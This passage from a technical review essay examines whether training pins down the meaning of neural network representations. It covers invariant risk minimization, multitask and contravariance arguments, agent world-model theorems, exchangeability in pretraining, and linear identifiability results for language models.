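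There may also be more than one invariant predictor. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, each of two features gives an invariant predictor when used alone, but no predictor that uses both is invariant. The first predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects the second because its training loss is lower, even though it does worse than the first wherever θ is positive.

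### The benchmark record

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, later built DomainBed, a benchmark that tests whether image classifiers work in new environments. They reported in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) that ordinary training, with then-current networks and data augmentation, did as well as the specialised methods.

More recent results are similar. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) list average accuracies of 63.3% for ordinary training and 61.6% for IRM across five DomainBed datasets. SWAD, which averages a network's weights from different points in training, reached 66.9% without an invariance penalty. Adding IRM to SWAD lowered the average to 65.4%.

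Even if invariant risk minimization found the causal features, it might not make predictions more accurate in new environments. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt selected causal features by hand for 16 prediction tasks on tabular data, in areas such as health and employment. Predictors that used all the available features were more accurate in new environments than predictors that used only the causal ones. This is a problem for the whole approach, because a better penalty would at best lead a model to the same causal features.

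The farm example suggests why this happens. With t = 1, using all four variables gives an error of 0.44, while leaving out the price gives 0.5. The price is still informative after a small shift, and discarding it raises the error more than the shift does. The predictor without the price is better only when t exceeds about 1.22.

Kostin and colleagues ask whether a few labelled examples from the new environment are enough to choose a predictor. They study linear regression with a set of candidate predictors trained on plentiful data from the old environments. Let Δ be the gap in error between the best candidate and the second best. The number of new examples needed, beyond a minimum that depends on the number of features, is roughly proportional to 1/Δ and to the logarithm of the number of candidates. With too few examples for the size of the gap, no algorithm can reliably match the better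 of two candidates.

In the farm example, Δ is 3.8 when t = 6 but only 0.08 when t = 1.5. Knowing what is invariant therefore helps most after a large shift, when a handful of examples can rule out the bad candidates. In the experiment on gene activity, a system with many unmeasured causes, invariant causal prediction accepted no set of variables, so the experiment had to use every subset as a candidate.

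### Replies and repairs

Defenders of IRM can reply that these results count only against particular penalties, and they have proposed better ones. Yoshida and Slavakis measure the derivative separately for each example and square it before averaging, so that errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. They also imitate environments more extreme than the real ones by weighting the real ones. If 80% of cow photographs show grass in one country and 90% in another, giving the first a weight of −1 and the second a weight of 2 imitates a country where 100% do. One version of their method uses the weights that make the penalty largest, and another penalises differences in the penalty between environments.

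These changes help, but they do not remove the need for varied environments. In one simulation, Yoshida and Slavakis measured the squared error in coefficients whose true value was 1. A predictor that ignored the invariant features would have an error of 1. The weighted version reduced the error from 0.49 to 0.22 when the noise levels of the two training environments were 0.2 and 2, but only from 1.42 to 1.01 when they were 0.2 and 0.6.

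Another reply is that the benchmarks contain the wrong kind of shift. IRM is meant for cases where a feature's relation to the label changes, as it does in Colored MNIST and in a similar dataset of coloured clothing pictures, Colored FashionMNIST. PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets, instead asks a network trained on some styles of picture, such as photographs and cartoons, to classify another, such as sketches. VLCS combines photographs from several collections. Yoshida and Slavakis report these test accuracies, with the version that penalises differences in the last row:

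| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Yoshida and Slavakis | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |

IRM gives large gains when a misleading feature reverses its relation to the label and almost none when the pictures merely look different, which supports the complaint. But researchers built both coloured datasets to contain the problem that IRM addresses, so the results don't show how often that problem occurs in practice. The complaint also doesn't explain Nastl and Hardt's findings, which come from ordinary tabular data.

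Arjovsky and colleagues anticipated part of this reply in 2019. In most image datasets, people label the pictures by looking at them, so the relation between picture and label is fairly stable and ordinary training should do well. They expected invariance to be more useful when the label has another source, such as a biopsy result that a network has to predict from an X-ray. They also mentioned self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts one part of its input from another, as language models do in pretraining.

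IRM as they defined it needs a label. Norman and Meir (2025) try to do without one in *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective*. Their linear method keeps the directions in which the data have the same distribution in every environment. In the earlier example, where the animals' sizes varied more in one country than in the other, it would keep the brightness of the day and discard the size of the animal. Without a label, the method has no basis for favouring the stable features that someone cares about over other stable features.

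Varied data may also make IRM's objective unnecessary. Vuong and colleagues prove that if the training environments together cover every combination of causal and environmental features, a predictor that is optimal in every training environment is also optimal in new ones. In the animal example, the training data would have to include cows on sand and camels on grass. Rosenfeld and colleagues likewise expect ordinary training to do as well as IRM once the training environments roughly cover the possibilities. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training could find an invariant predictor if the network can represent one that makes no errors in any environment, though they think this would take data from "lots of environments".

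## Whether competence at many tasks leaves fewer possible representations

Invariant risk minimization uses several environments that share one prediction task. A different argument for determinate concepts relies on the number of tasks:

1. Each task rules out the representations that can't support it.
2. A model that is competent at more tasks must avoid everything that any of them rules out.
3. So fewer representations remain for a model that is competent at more tasks.

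Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call a version of this idea the contravariance principle. They argue that a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike, and they use this to explain why networks trained on hard tasks come to resemble brains. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to large AI models and call it the multitask scaling hypothesis. They treat every training example and task as a constraint, and expect general models to converge because few representations satisfy all the constraints.

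### From "fewer" to "one"

Suppose a network has to report the size of the cow in a photograph. A representation that keeps only size is enough. If the network must also report the brightness of the day, the second task rules that representation out. But a third task, reporting whether the cow is among the largest tenth, rules out nothing new, because size already determines the answer. A million more tasks about size and brightness could be equally redundant. So adding a task guarantees only that the number of possible representations doesn't grow.

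Recoding is a bigger problem, because training on more tasks can stop a network from discarding information but doesn't determine how the network stores what it keeps. As in the rotation example, a network that stores two blends of size and brightness can still do all three tasks if its later layers undo the blending. In the extreme case, the raw pixels are enough for every task the photograph can support, provided the later layers can compute any function.

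So an argument for uniqueness depends on limiting what the later layers can do. Linear layers, for example, can't unwind a spiral, but they can still undo any linear blend.

### Tasks that use only a few features

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) prove such a result in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* for tasks that share one representation with m features but have separate linear final layers. If the features vary enough, m tasks with linearly independent weights determine the representation up to an invertible linear map. Further tasks can't remove this ambiguity, because each final layer can undo the map.

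They also assume that most tasks need only some of the features, and forbid each final layer from using more features than its task needs. A task that depends on size alone needs one coordinate of the true representation but both coordinates of the blended one, so the restriction rules out the blend.

The tasks must vary in the right way, as one of their counterexamples shows. Let the true features be a, b and c, and let three tasks predict a + b, a + c and b + c. Now suppose a network learns other coordinates p, q and r, where

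a = 3p − q − r, b = −p + q + 3r and c = p + 3q + r.

In these coordinates the three answers are 2p + 2r, 4p + 2q and 4q + 4r. Each task still uses exactly two coordinates, so the restriction permits the false representation. A fourth task that predicts 10a + 10b would not rule it out, but one that predicts 2a + b would, because its answer is 5p − q + r, which uses three coordinates.

The theorem rules out every such coincidence by assuming infinitely many tasks whose weights vary continuously. It also requires that, for every feature, the tasks that don't use it collectively use all the others. Otherwise, two features that tasks always use together could remain blended.

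This second requirement is fairly cheap to meet if tasks choose their features at random. Lachapelle and colleagues bound the probability of failure after T tasks by

m(m − 1)(1 − p(1 − p))ᵀ,

where p is now the probability that a task uses a given feature. With six features and p = 1/2, 30 tasks bring the bound below 1%. With 1,000 features, each relevant to 1% of tasks, it takes about 1,850. Real tasks probably don't choose their features independently, however, and the formula doesn't cover the requirement on the weights.

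The experiments used 3D Shapes, a set of simple images that vary in six ways, such as floor colour and object orientation. Each task had 50 labelled images, and new tasks kept arriving during training. With the sparsity penalty, the learned coordinates had an average correlation of 0.99 with the true features. Without the penalty, the average was 0.63, even though the representation was still a linear recoding of those features. When the true features were strongly correlated, the penalised method still reached 0.96, an advantage over the theorems that require independent latent variables.

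The penalty stopped helping when every task depended on all six features. The high scores also come from using the best penalty strength, which Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge is hard to choose without knowing the true features, because prediction error on new data can't show whether the coordinates are right.

### Locating a point with yes-or-no questions

The result in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) doesn't require sparse tasks. The network receives a series of noisy measurements of a hidden point with D coordinates, scrambled by a fixed nonlinear function. It must perform many tasks at once, each of which is to decide which side of a flat boundary the point lies on.

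The proof depends on the network reporting correct probabilities. Suppose the accumulated measurements locate the point with a standard error of 0.1. If the network gives an 84% probability that size is above 0, its best estimate of size must be about 0.1, one standard error past the boundary. If it also gives a 97.7% probability that 0.6 × size + 0.8 × brightness is above 0, the estimate lies 0.2 past that boundary. Combining the two results gives a brightness of 0.175. D boundaries facing independent directions are enough to locate a point in D dimensions, but parallel boundaries would repeat the same information.

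Noise is essential here because without it, every probability would be 0 or 1 and would indicate only the side of the boundary, not the distance from it. The output layer applies a roughly S-shaped function to a linear combination of activations, so the network must store these distances in a form that a linear probe can read.

The experiments largely agree with the theorem. In the two-dimensional case, Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process measurements one at a time, and fitted a linear probe to predict the true coordinates using points from three quarters of the space. In the remaining quarter, the probe explained a median of 96% of the variance, compared with 97% when it was fitted on all four. Performance was poor when there were fewer tasks than dimensions. GPT-2 transformers, a type of language model architecture, did well once there were as many tasks as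 dimensions.

Vafidis and colleagues call the result disentangled because, with many random boundaries, the network stores the coordinates along perpendicular directions. This is weaker than finding the coordinates themselves, since random boundaries do not favor any one set of perpendicular axes and so leave roughly a rotation undetermined. Individual units in the trained networks also responded to both coordinates. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that task diversity could explain why language models acquire concepts that people can interpret, but the theorem would apply equally to blends of those concepts that nobody uses.

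### Networks with no spare units

A network's nonlinearities can also limit recoding. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) study networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If a unit's input is size, the slope of its response changes where size is zero. If the input is size plus brightness, the slope changes where that sum is zero, so no linear map can convert one unit's response into the other's.

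Suppose the corresponding layers of two networks differ only by a linear map and a shift, both before and after such a nonlinearity. Yamins and Nayebi prove that every unit that makes a real difference to the task in one network must then match a unit in the other, apart from scale. For example, if a task requires at least 60 of a layer's 100 units, at least 60 units must match.

They then prove that if two networks match at the final layer, and no layer has redundant units, the earlier layers also match, unit by unit. Exceptions require coincidences among the weights so exact that random weights would almost never produce them.

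This is the closest formal version of the contravariance principle, and it removes much more ambiguity than counting tasks does. But it depends heavily on networks having no spare units, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks come close enough to that and whether training favours the exceptional weights. In transformers, the unit-by-unit result doesn't apply to the residual stream, the running total that carries information from one layer to the next. The theorem also compares two solutions to the same task, whereas Huh and colleagues expect agreement between models trained on different tasks.

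### What an agent's choices reveal

Other theorems concern agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve goals. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes the best decision under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure.

The proof recovers that structure from the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent decides whether to buy feed. Buying gains 1 if the grass fails and loses 1 if it grows. During a drought the grass fails with a probability q that the researcher doesn't know. The researcher now describes a lottery to the agent: with probability p there will be a drought, and otherwise someone will irrigate the field so that the grass certainly grows. The expected gain from buying is

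p(2q − 1) − (1 − p) = 2pq − 1.

The best decision switches when p = 1/(2q). If the agent starts buying feed at p = 0.625, then q = 0.8. Repeating the exercise with forced rain would show whether rain affects the grass. With enough such lotteries, the researcher can recover the causal graph and its probabilities, apart from rare, finely tuned exceptions. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong, with an error proportional to the shortfall.

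The theorem covers only the variables that influence the agent's success, so an agent could ignore everything else. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, as when a classifier labels a picture. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later result that extends the conclusion to agents whose actions do change it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that act repeatedly in an environment they can fully observe. A goal here is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far its chance of success falls below that of the best possible agent. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, a researcher can recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

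√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, a researcher might ask a robot to choose whether a gate will open at most k times or more than k times, then push it 100 times. The robot succeeds if its choice turns out to be right. If the gate opens on 70% of pushes, a competent robot will switch from choosing "more than k" to choosing "at most k" as the researcher raises k past about 70.

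An agent can be fairly unreliable and still need an accurate model. If it succeeds half as often as the best possible agent on sequences of 101 sub-goals, its model's estimate of a 50% probability is off by at most 10 percentage points. With 10,001 sub-goals, the error is at most 1 point. The estimate can be much less useful for rare events. With 101 sub-goals, an estimate of a 0.1% probability could be off by 0.6 points, six times the probability. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need a world model, because it can know which action is best without knowing how likely each result is.

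These theorems show that capable agents must have certain information, but not how they store it. The researcher extracts the model from choices alone, so two agents that always choose alike yield the same model even if one stores size and brightness and the other stores blends of the two. In principle, the researcher could extract the same model from a lookup table that lists the right action for every history and goal. The researcher also specifies the variables or states in advance, so recovering facts about pasture from an agent's choices doesn't show that the agent divides the world into pasture and other things.

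*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) goes further. As Yamins and Nayebi summarise it, if two minimal agents perform almost perfectly on the same tasks, an invertible map must connect their internal states. But, as with the spiral, such a map need not preserve what a linear probe can decode.

### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a system that predicts well also has a coherent model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes, using shortest routes for some models and random walks through the streets for others. They then had the models generate routes between pairs of places that hadn't appeared together in training.

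One of their tests uses the fact that two routes ending at the same intersection allow the same continuations. If a model accepts "left, left, right" after one route but rejects it after the other, it doesn't treat the routes as ending at the same place. The model trained on random walks scored 100% when the test compared only the next turn, but 50% when it compared longer continuations.

They also tested models that play Othello, a board game. When they replaced a model's chosen move with another legal one, the model trained on synthetic games continued almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Championship players avoid most legal positions, so this result fits the idea that broader data leave fewer workable shortcuts. But the taxi model trained on random walks, which were also broad, still failed half of the longer tests.

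*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) applies a similar idea to physics. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets, and it predicted their future positions accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. In Newton's theory, the gravity between two bodies depends on their masses and the inverse square of the distance between them. The model's predictions instead implied a nonsensical law, which changed with the part of the data they examined. They conclude that the model had learned a collection of rules of thumb.

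A defender of the multitask argument could reply that predicting positions is only one task. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately before Newton explained them with forces, so a model may not need forces to predict where a planet will go. This reasonably explains why the law of gravity was missing, but not why the implied law varied from one part of the data to another.

These results also don't contradict the agent theorems, which assume good performance across a wide range of changes or long-term goals. Predicting the next turn is closer to pursuing an immediate outcome, which doesn't require a world model. The experiments do show that competence is easy to overestimate, because a model can look nearly perfect on ordinary predictions and still fall far short of what the theorems assume.

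### A small world with seven tasks

Park (2026) tested the multitask hypothesis more directly in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. The world consisted of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Transformers were given only code numbers for the cities and the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities or the area of a triangle, and never the coordinates themselves.

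Models trained on a single task answered accurately but often arranged the cities differently, and changing just the random seed could alter the arrangement substantially. Park then compared pairs of models that were each trained on two or three tasks and shared none. Their similarity scores were clearly higher, levelling off at about 0.85 out of 1 in most of the layers Park examined. A model trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities in a recognisable world map.

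This is good evidence that more tasks can make representations more alike, since the single-task models were also accurate. It is weaker evidence that only one representation is possible, because the scores were below 1 and the measure ignores rotation, so even a perfect score would leave the axes undetermined. All seven tasks also depended on the same two coordinates, which makes this world much simpler than the one ordinary text describes.

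Park next added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the seven-task model further on questions about them. When these questions concerned angles, the model could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but when they concerned distances, it could use the new cities only for questions about distance. Adding distance-like tasks to a mixture of questions even made the new cities harder to integrate. Competence at all seven tasks had produced a shared map of the original cities, but it didn't ensure that the model would place a new city on that map.

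## What ordinary pretraining fixes

Developers usually pretrain large language models by pooling text from many sources, shuffling it and training a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They don't use the environment labels, interventions or sparsity penalties that most of the theorems so far rely on. How far this training pins down the meaning of the learned representations depends partly on whether a model can recover the missing information about sources from the text, and partly on what the prediction objective fixes by itself.

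### Documents as environments

Shuffling changes the order of the documents but usually leaves each document intact, which preserves a good deal of information. Suppose each document lists the animals a farmer saw. Half of the farmers live in a pasture region, where 90% of the animals are cows and the rest are camels, and half live in a desert region, where the proportions are reversed. If the documents are cut into single words and shuffled, half the words are "cow", just as they would be if all the farmers lived in one region with equal numbers of each animal. But if the documents stay intact, two words from the same document match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% if there were only one region.

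A good predictor has to use the words so far as evidence about where the farmer lives. After "cow" it should give another "cow" a probability of 82%, and after "cow, cow" about 89%.

The general principle is a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1931. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its items doesn't change its probability. De Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence always behaves as if someone first drew a hidden parameter θ and then drew each item independently from a distribution that depends on θ:

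p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | θ) ··· p(xₙ | θ) p(θ) dθ.

In the example, θ is the farmer's country. If θ has only one possible value, the items are independent samples from one distribution, which is the single-environment case.

Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, treat every environment as a new draw of θ. They show that several results on independent and causally connected variables, including those for time-contrastive learning, depend on θ having more than one value. In this framework, it does not matter whether θ changes because of an experiment or because two sources happen to differ.

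Grouped data can also reveal the direction of causation. Suppose that in two countries, 80% of cows on rich pasture are large, compared with 40% on poor pasture. Half the cows in the first country graze on rich pasture, and 80% in the second. The share of large cows that graze on rich pasture then rises from 67% in the first country to 89% in the second, while the share of cows on rich pasture that are large stays the same. The stable relation therefore runs from pasture to size, whereas a single pooled table would fit either direction equally well. *Causal de Finetti* (2022) proves that exchangeable data can separate the two directions, and Reizinger and colleagues show that it is enough for either the cause or the mechanism to vary.

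Two other papers apply de Finetti's idea to language. In an example from *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024), the hidden environment is a patient's mental state and the sequence consists of questions and answers. A model's loss in predicting the sequence measures how well it quantifies uncertainty about the patient. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) treats a document's topic as the hidden parameter. It also points out that text isn't really exchangeable, because word order matters, and suggests that larger units such as sentences may be closer to exchangeable.

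The other sentences in a document provide evidence about the source of the current one. This partly answers the earlier objection that a learner can't usually guess a missing label from the data. In Hyvärinen and colleagues' counterexample, by contrast, the label came from the same observation that the learner was trying to explain.

Ordinary pretraining doesn't restore everything the theorems need. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that a hidden parameter θ exists, but not that the concepts in the text are independent once θ is known, or that a network stores them separately. Time-contrastive learning also assumes that the learner observes the environment. Reizinger and colleagues mention a variant for hidden Markov models, a kind of time-series model, that drops this requirement.

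### Volume, variety and sufficient variability

The identifiability theorems require the sources in a corpus to differ in enough independent ways. People often call a corpus "diverse" without separating this kind of variation from the amount of text or the number of sources.

A corpus can lack this kind of variety, just as the countries whose two variances always changed by the same factor did. If formality and technicality rose together by the same amount in every source, neither more sources like these nor more text from each one would separate them.

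If a few sources broke the pattern slightly, more text would help by making that small difference easier to estimate. Reizinger and colleagues note that sets of environments can meet the formal requirement and still differ greatly in numerical stability, and that most papers avoid this problem by assuming unlimited data.

*Invariant Language Modeling* (2021), which trains language models on labelled environments, also argues against simply maximising the number of environments. According to the paper, dividing data into environments should help only if the division reflects assumptions about how the data arose. In one experiment, the environments were English and Farsi Wikipedia, which share almost no vocabulary, and training on both improved the model's predictions in each language. This improvement doesn't show that training on both languages left only one possible representation.

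Different sources of text may also describe the same thing differently, which means the mixing function changes along with the latent variables. Reizinger and colleagues prove that time-contrastive learning can tolerate some such changes, which they compare to examining one patient with several diagnostic methods. But the changes must act on each latent variable separately, before a mixing step that all the sources share. This condition might well fail when two communities draw the boundary of "justice" in different places.

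### What identical predictions fix

Next-token prediction fixes part of the representation even without environments. At its last step, a language model has a vector f(x) for the text so far and a vector g(y) for each possible next token. It computes

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, compare the probabilities of two tokens, A and B. The sum cancels, which leaves

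log [p(A | x) / p(B | x)] = (g(A) − g(B))·f(x).

Now suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′, makes exactly the same predictions. Then

(g(A) − g(B))·f(x) = (g′(A) − g′(B))·f′(x).

Each pair of tokens gives one such equation. If f(x) contains M numbers, choose M pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, and make these vectors the columns of matrices L and L′. The equations become

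Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and therefore f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x).

The matrix on the right is the same for every text x, so a single invertible linear map converts one model's last-layer representation into the other's.

A two-dimensional example shows what pretraining leaves undetermined. In one model, the tokens "cow", "goat" and "camel" have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). In another, they have the vectors (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If the first model represents some text as (2, 1), the tokens score 2, 1 and 0. To get the same scores, the second model must represent that text as (1, 1). In general, where the first model stores (f₁, f₂), the second stores (f₁ − f₂, f₂). The second model can therefore store a linear mix of the first model's coordinates, but not a nonlinear distortion of them such as a spiral. More text would not remove the mixing, because the two models already give the same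 scores on every text.

The argument works only with at least M + 1 tokens. With only "cow" and "camel", there would be one equation for two unknowns, and a network could fill the rest of its representation with anything. Language models easily meet this condition. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, while the smallest version's representation has 768 numbers. Roeder and colleagues call it a diversity condition, but it concerns the output vectors, not the sources of the text. A model trained only on recipes could satisfy it, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a varied corpus to fix more of the last layer than a narrow one.

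Roeder and colleagues also checked how closely trained networks approach this ideal. They ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the models' last layers were much more similar to one another, up to a linear transformation, than three earlier layers were. In separate experiments with image networks, the similarity between training runs rose with the amount of data and the number of hidden units. They warn that a dataset can pin down a biased representation just as firmly as a fair one, so agreement across runs does not show that a representation matches the world.

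The GPT-2 comparison goes slightly beyond their theorem, because the four models have representations of different widths. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a version that allows different widths and drops the diversity condition. Two models make the same predictions exactly when the parts of their representations that affect predictions match up to an invertible linear map. The remaining parts can differ in any way. For example, if a model stores three numbers but its token vectors differ from one another only in the first two, the third number has no effect on any prediction. A probe that reads truth from that third number might find nothing in a second model with identical predictions.

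Marconato and colleagues use this to explain the familiar pattern that the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". The parts of these vectors that affect predictions are parallel exactly when the log-odds of "easy" against "easiest" are always proportional to the log-odds of "lucky" against "luckiest". Because this condition depends only on the predictions, the pattern holds either in every model that makes the same predictions or in none of them. It needn't reflect meaning, and they point out that vectors between strings of random characters could be parallel in the same way.

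The result assumes that both models have the same vocabulary. To apply it to separately trained models, one also has to assume that they match the true distribution of text perfectly. They can't match it exactly, because the formula for p(y | x) gives some probability even to the many strings that never occur.

### When predictions are only nearly identical

Two trained models never agree perfectly, and the cancellation argument is sensitive to small disagreements. Suppose one model gives an implausible token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. The argument uses log probabilities, which differ here by 6.9. But disagreement is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from using the second model's predictions when the first model's are correct. If one other token takes the remaining probability, the KL divergence is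 only about 0.000006.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even though no linear map comes close to matching their representations. In their construction, both models cluster each class of input near the output vector of its label, but the second model arranges the clusters differently, so each has different neighbours. This arrangement affects the models' outputs only through the tiny probabilities they assign to neighbouring labels. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident, so those probabilities shrink towards zero, and so does the KL divergence.

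In a numerical version, as the length of the output vectors increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. But even after the best linear matching, the average correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Something similar can happen in training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One run placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and another placed them between automobiles and horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between the representations was only 0.55. But the models' predictions also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, which isn't small. So the pair shows that equally good models can differ internally, but not that models with nearly the same predictions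 do.

They also define a distance for which closeness is enough. It compares the models' log-probabilities, measures how much the rescaled differences vary, and takes the worst case over the chosen labels and inputs. An unlikely label therefore counts as much as a likely one. If the distance is at most ε, then

dissimilarity of the representations ≤ 2Mε,

where the dissimilarity can't exceed 1. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for a two-dimensional representation and about 0.00065 for one with 768 numbers. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 models was about 1.55. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose. In their simulations, widening the hidden layers from 16 to 256 units reduced both the distance and the dissimilarity, including in cases where the bound was uninformative.

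It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models, and the theorem does not settle the question. Language models share the weakness, because only a few tokens are plausible in most contexts. But for almost any token, a large corpus contains some contexts where that token is plausible, and those contexts should constrain its vector more than ten image classes would.

### Earlier layers

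Interpretability researchers often study the middle layers of a network, where the cancellation argument fails because several nonlinear layers separate the representation from the output. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* contains a theorem about these layers. The theorem assumes that all optimally trained networks compute the same outputs, and that the later layers roughly preserve distances.

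If the later layers preserved distances exactly, the argument would be short. Two runs give the same outputs, so the distance between any two outputs is the same in both. The distance between the corresponding points in the middle layer must then be the same in both as well, and two sets of points with identical distances can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. If the later layers can stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of up to 1 + L, the match has an error of at most

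c√(2L + L²)Δ,

where c and Δ don't depend on the model. The square root makes this demanding. Distortion of 1% still gives a factor of 0.14, and distortion of 10% gives 0.46. Layers that discard information, as a classifier does when it maps many different cows to one label, can violate the assumption badly. Nelson and colleagues say that the condition is hard to test, although some common training techniques push networks towards it. In small networks where they could control the distortion, less distortion did go with better agreement between runs.

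They also measured how closely separately trained models agree. The table gives the average error left after the best matching of each kind, as a fraction of the representation's diameter. "Rotation" here also allows a change of overall scale. A masked autoencoder is a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of its input, here images.

| Pair of models | Reordering | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
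| Pythia-160M, a small language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| A masked autoencoder | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Nelson and colleagues seem generous in describing the linear agreement between the language models as excellent and in line with the theorem of Roeder and colleagues. A linear map removed about 40% of the error that remained after reordering the Pythia coordinates, compared with about 80% for the masked autoencoder. The remaining error of 0.131 is a fraction of the diameter, the largest distance between any two points, so it would be a larger fraction of the typical distance between points. Perfectly optimised models would have no error left. The result is good evidence that retraining preserves much of the representation, but it falls well short of showing that retraining changes only the choice of axes.

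Nelson and colleagues then tried to remove the rotation by applying independent component analysis to each model separately. This achieved 25% of the best rotation's improvement for the Pythia pair and 59% for the masked autoencoder. So each model's own activations contain some information about preferred axes, though it is fairly weak for the language model.

### Whether the stable part consists of human concepts

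Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, make a stronger claim, that next-token prediction recovers human-interpretable concepts up to a linear map. They assume that hidden discrete concepts c, such as a text's topic and sentiment, generate both the context x and the next token y. The probability of the next token is then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x),

with the sum over all combinations of concepts. By setting this equal to the model's own formula for p(y | x), they derive

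f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b.

The bracket contains the log-probability of every combination of concepts given the context, A is a fixed matrix, and b is a fixed vector. If this formula is right, it helps explain why linear probes and steering vectors work, because changing the probability of one concept moves the representation in a consistent direction.

The linear relationship here is much weaker than the one in Roeder and colleagues' theorem, because the map A needn't be invertible. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations. If the representation has 4,096 numbers, A compresses more than a million log-probabilities into those numbers, so very different sets of probabilities can produce the same representation. The representation may still preserve a particular concept, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

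The theorem also can't single out the concepts people use. Suppose the true concepts are whether a text is positive and whether it is excited. We could replace "excited" with an odd concept, "match", which holds for texts that are positive and excited or negative and calm. Both pairs of concepts sort texts into the same four groups, but in a different order, and reordering the columns of A absorbs the change. The theorem therefore applies equally to both pairs. Liu and colleagues assume that the hidden variables are interpretable, but the proof doesn't use this assumption.

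Some of Liu and colleagues' conditions are also demanding. Their approximation becomes accurate as the context and the next token together come closer to determining every concept, yet they motivate their model partly by pointing out that a speaker's intent or tone may not be clear from the text. They also need a set of tokens whose observation hardly changes the probabilities of the concepts. They argue that this is natural because each concept can produce many different tokens.

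Their test on real models used pairs of expressions that differ only in one of 27 binary concepts. For each concept, they computed the difference between the paired representations and trained a linear classifier. In the Llama-2 and Pythia models, each classifier aligned with the difference for its own concept and much less with the others. This agrees with the theory, though some agreement is unsurprising because the differences and classifiers come from the same pairs. The test shows that these 27 concepts have fairly distinct directions, but because people chose them, it leaves open whether many other, less natural concepts do too.

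### What a nearly perfect score can miss

Some models learn by filling in hidden parts of a text instead of predicting the next token. Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, ask whether a nearly perfect score at this task means a model has learned the right distribution. Their results concern probabilities over whole texts and don't directly address representations.

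Cai and Shi's main example is a corpus of code and prose. Suppose the true shares are equal, but a model behaves as if 90% of the texts were code. When the visible words fit code and prose equally well, the model gives code a probability of 90% instead of 50%, which makes its predictions worse. When the visible words favour code by a million to one, the model's odds are nine million to one. Both odds make code nearly certain, so the wrong shares barely affect the model's predictions. Cai and Shi call this insensitivity mode blindness. They prove that if long contexts reveal the type of text, and training uses only long contexts, the penalty for wrong shares falls exponentially with the length of the context.

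The penalty is roughly proportional to the uncertainty that remains about the type of text after the model has seen the context. A long context reveals the source, which lets a document act as an environment but also removes the signal about how common each source is.

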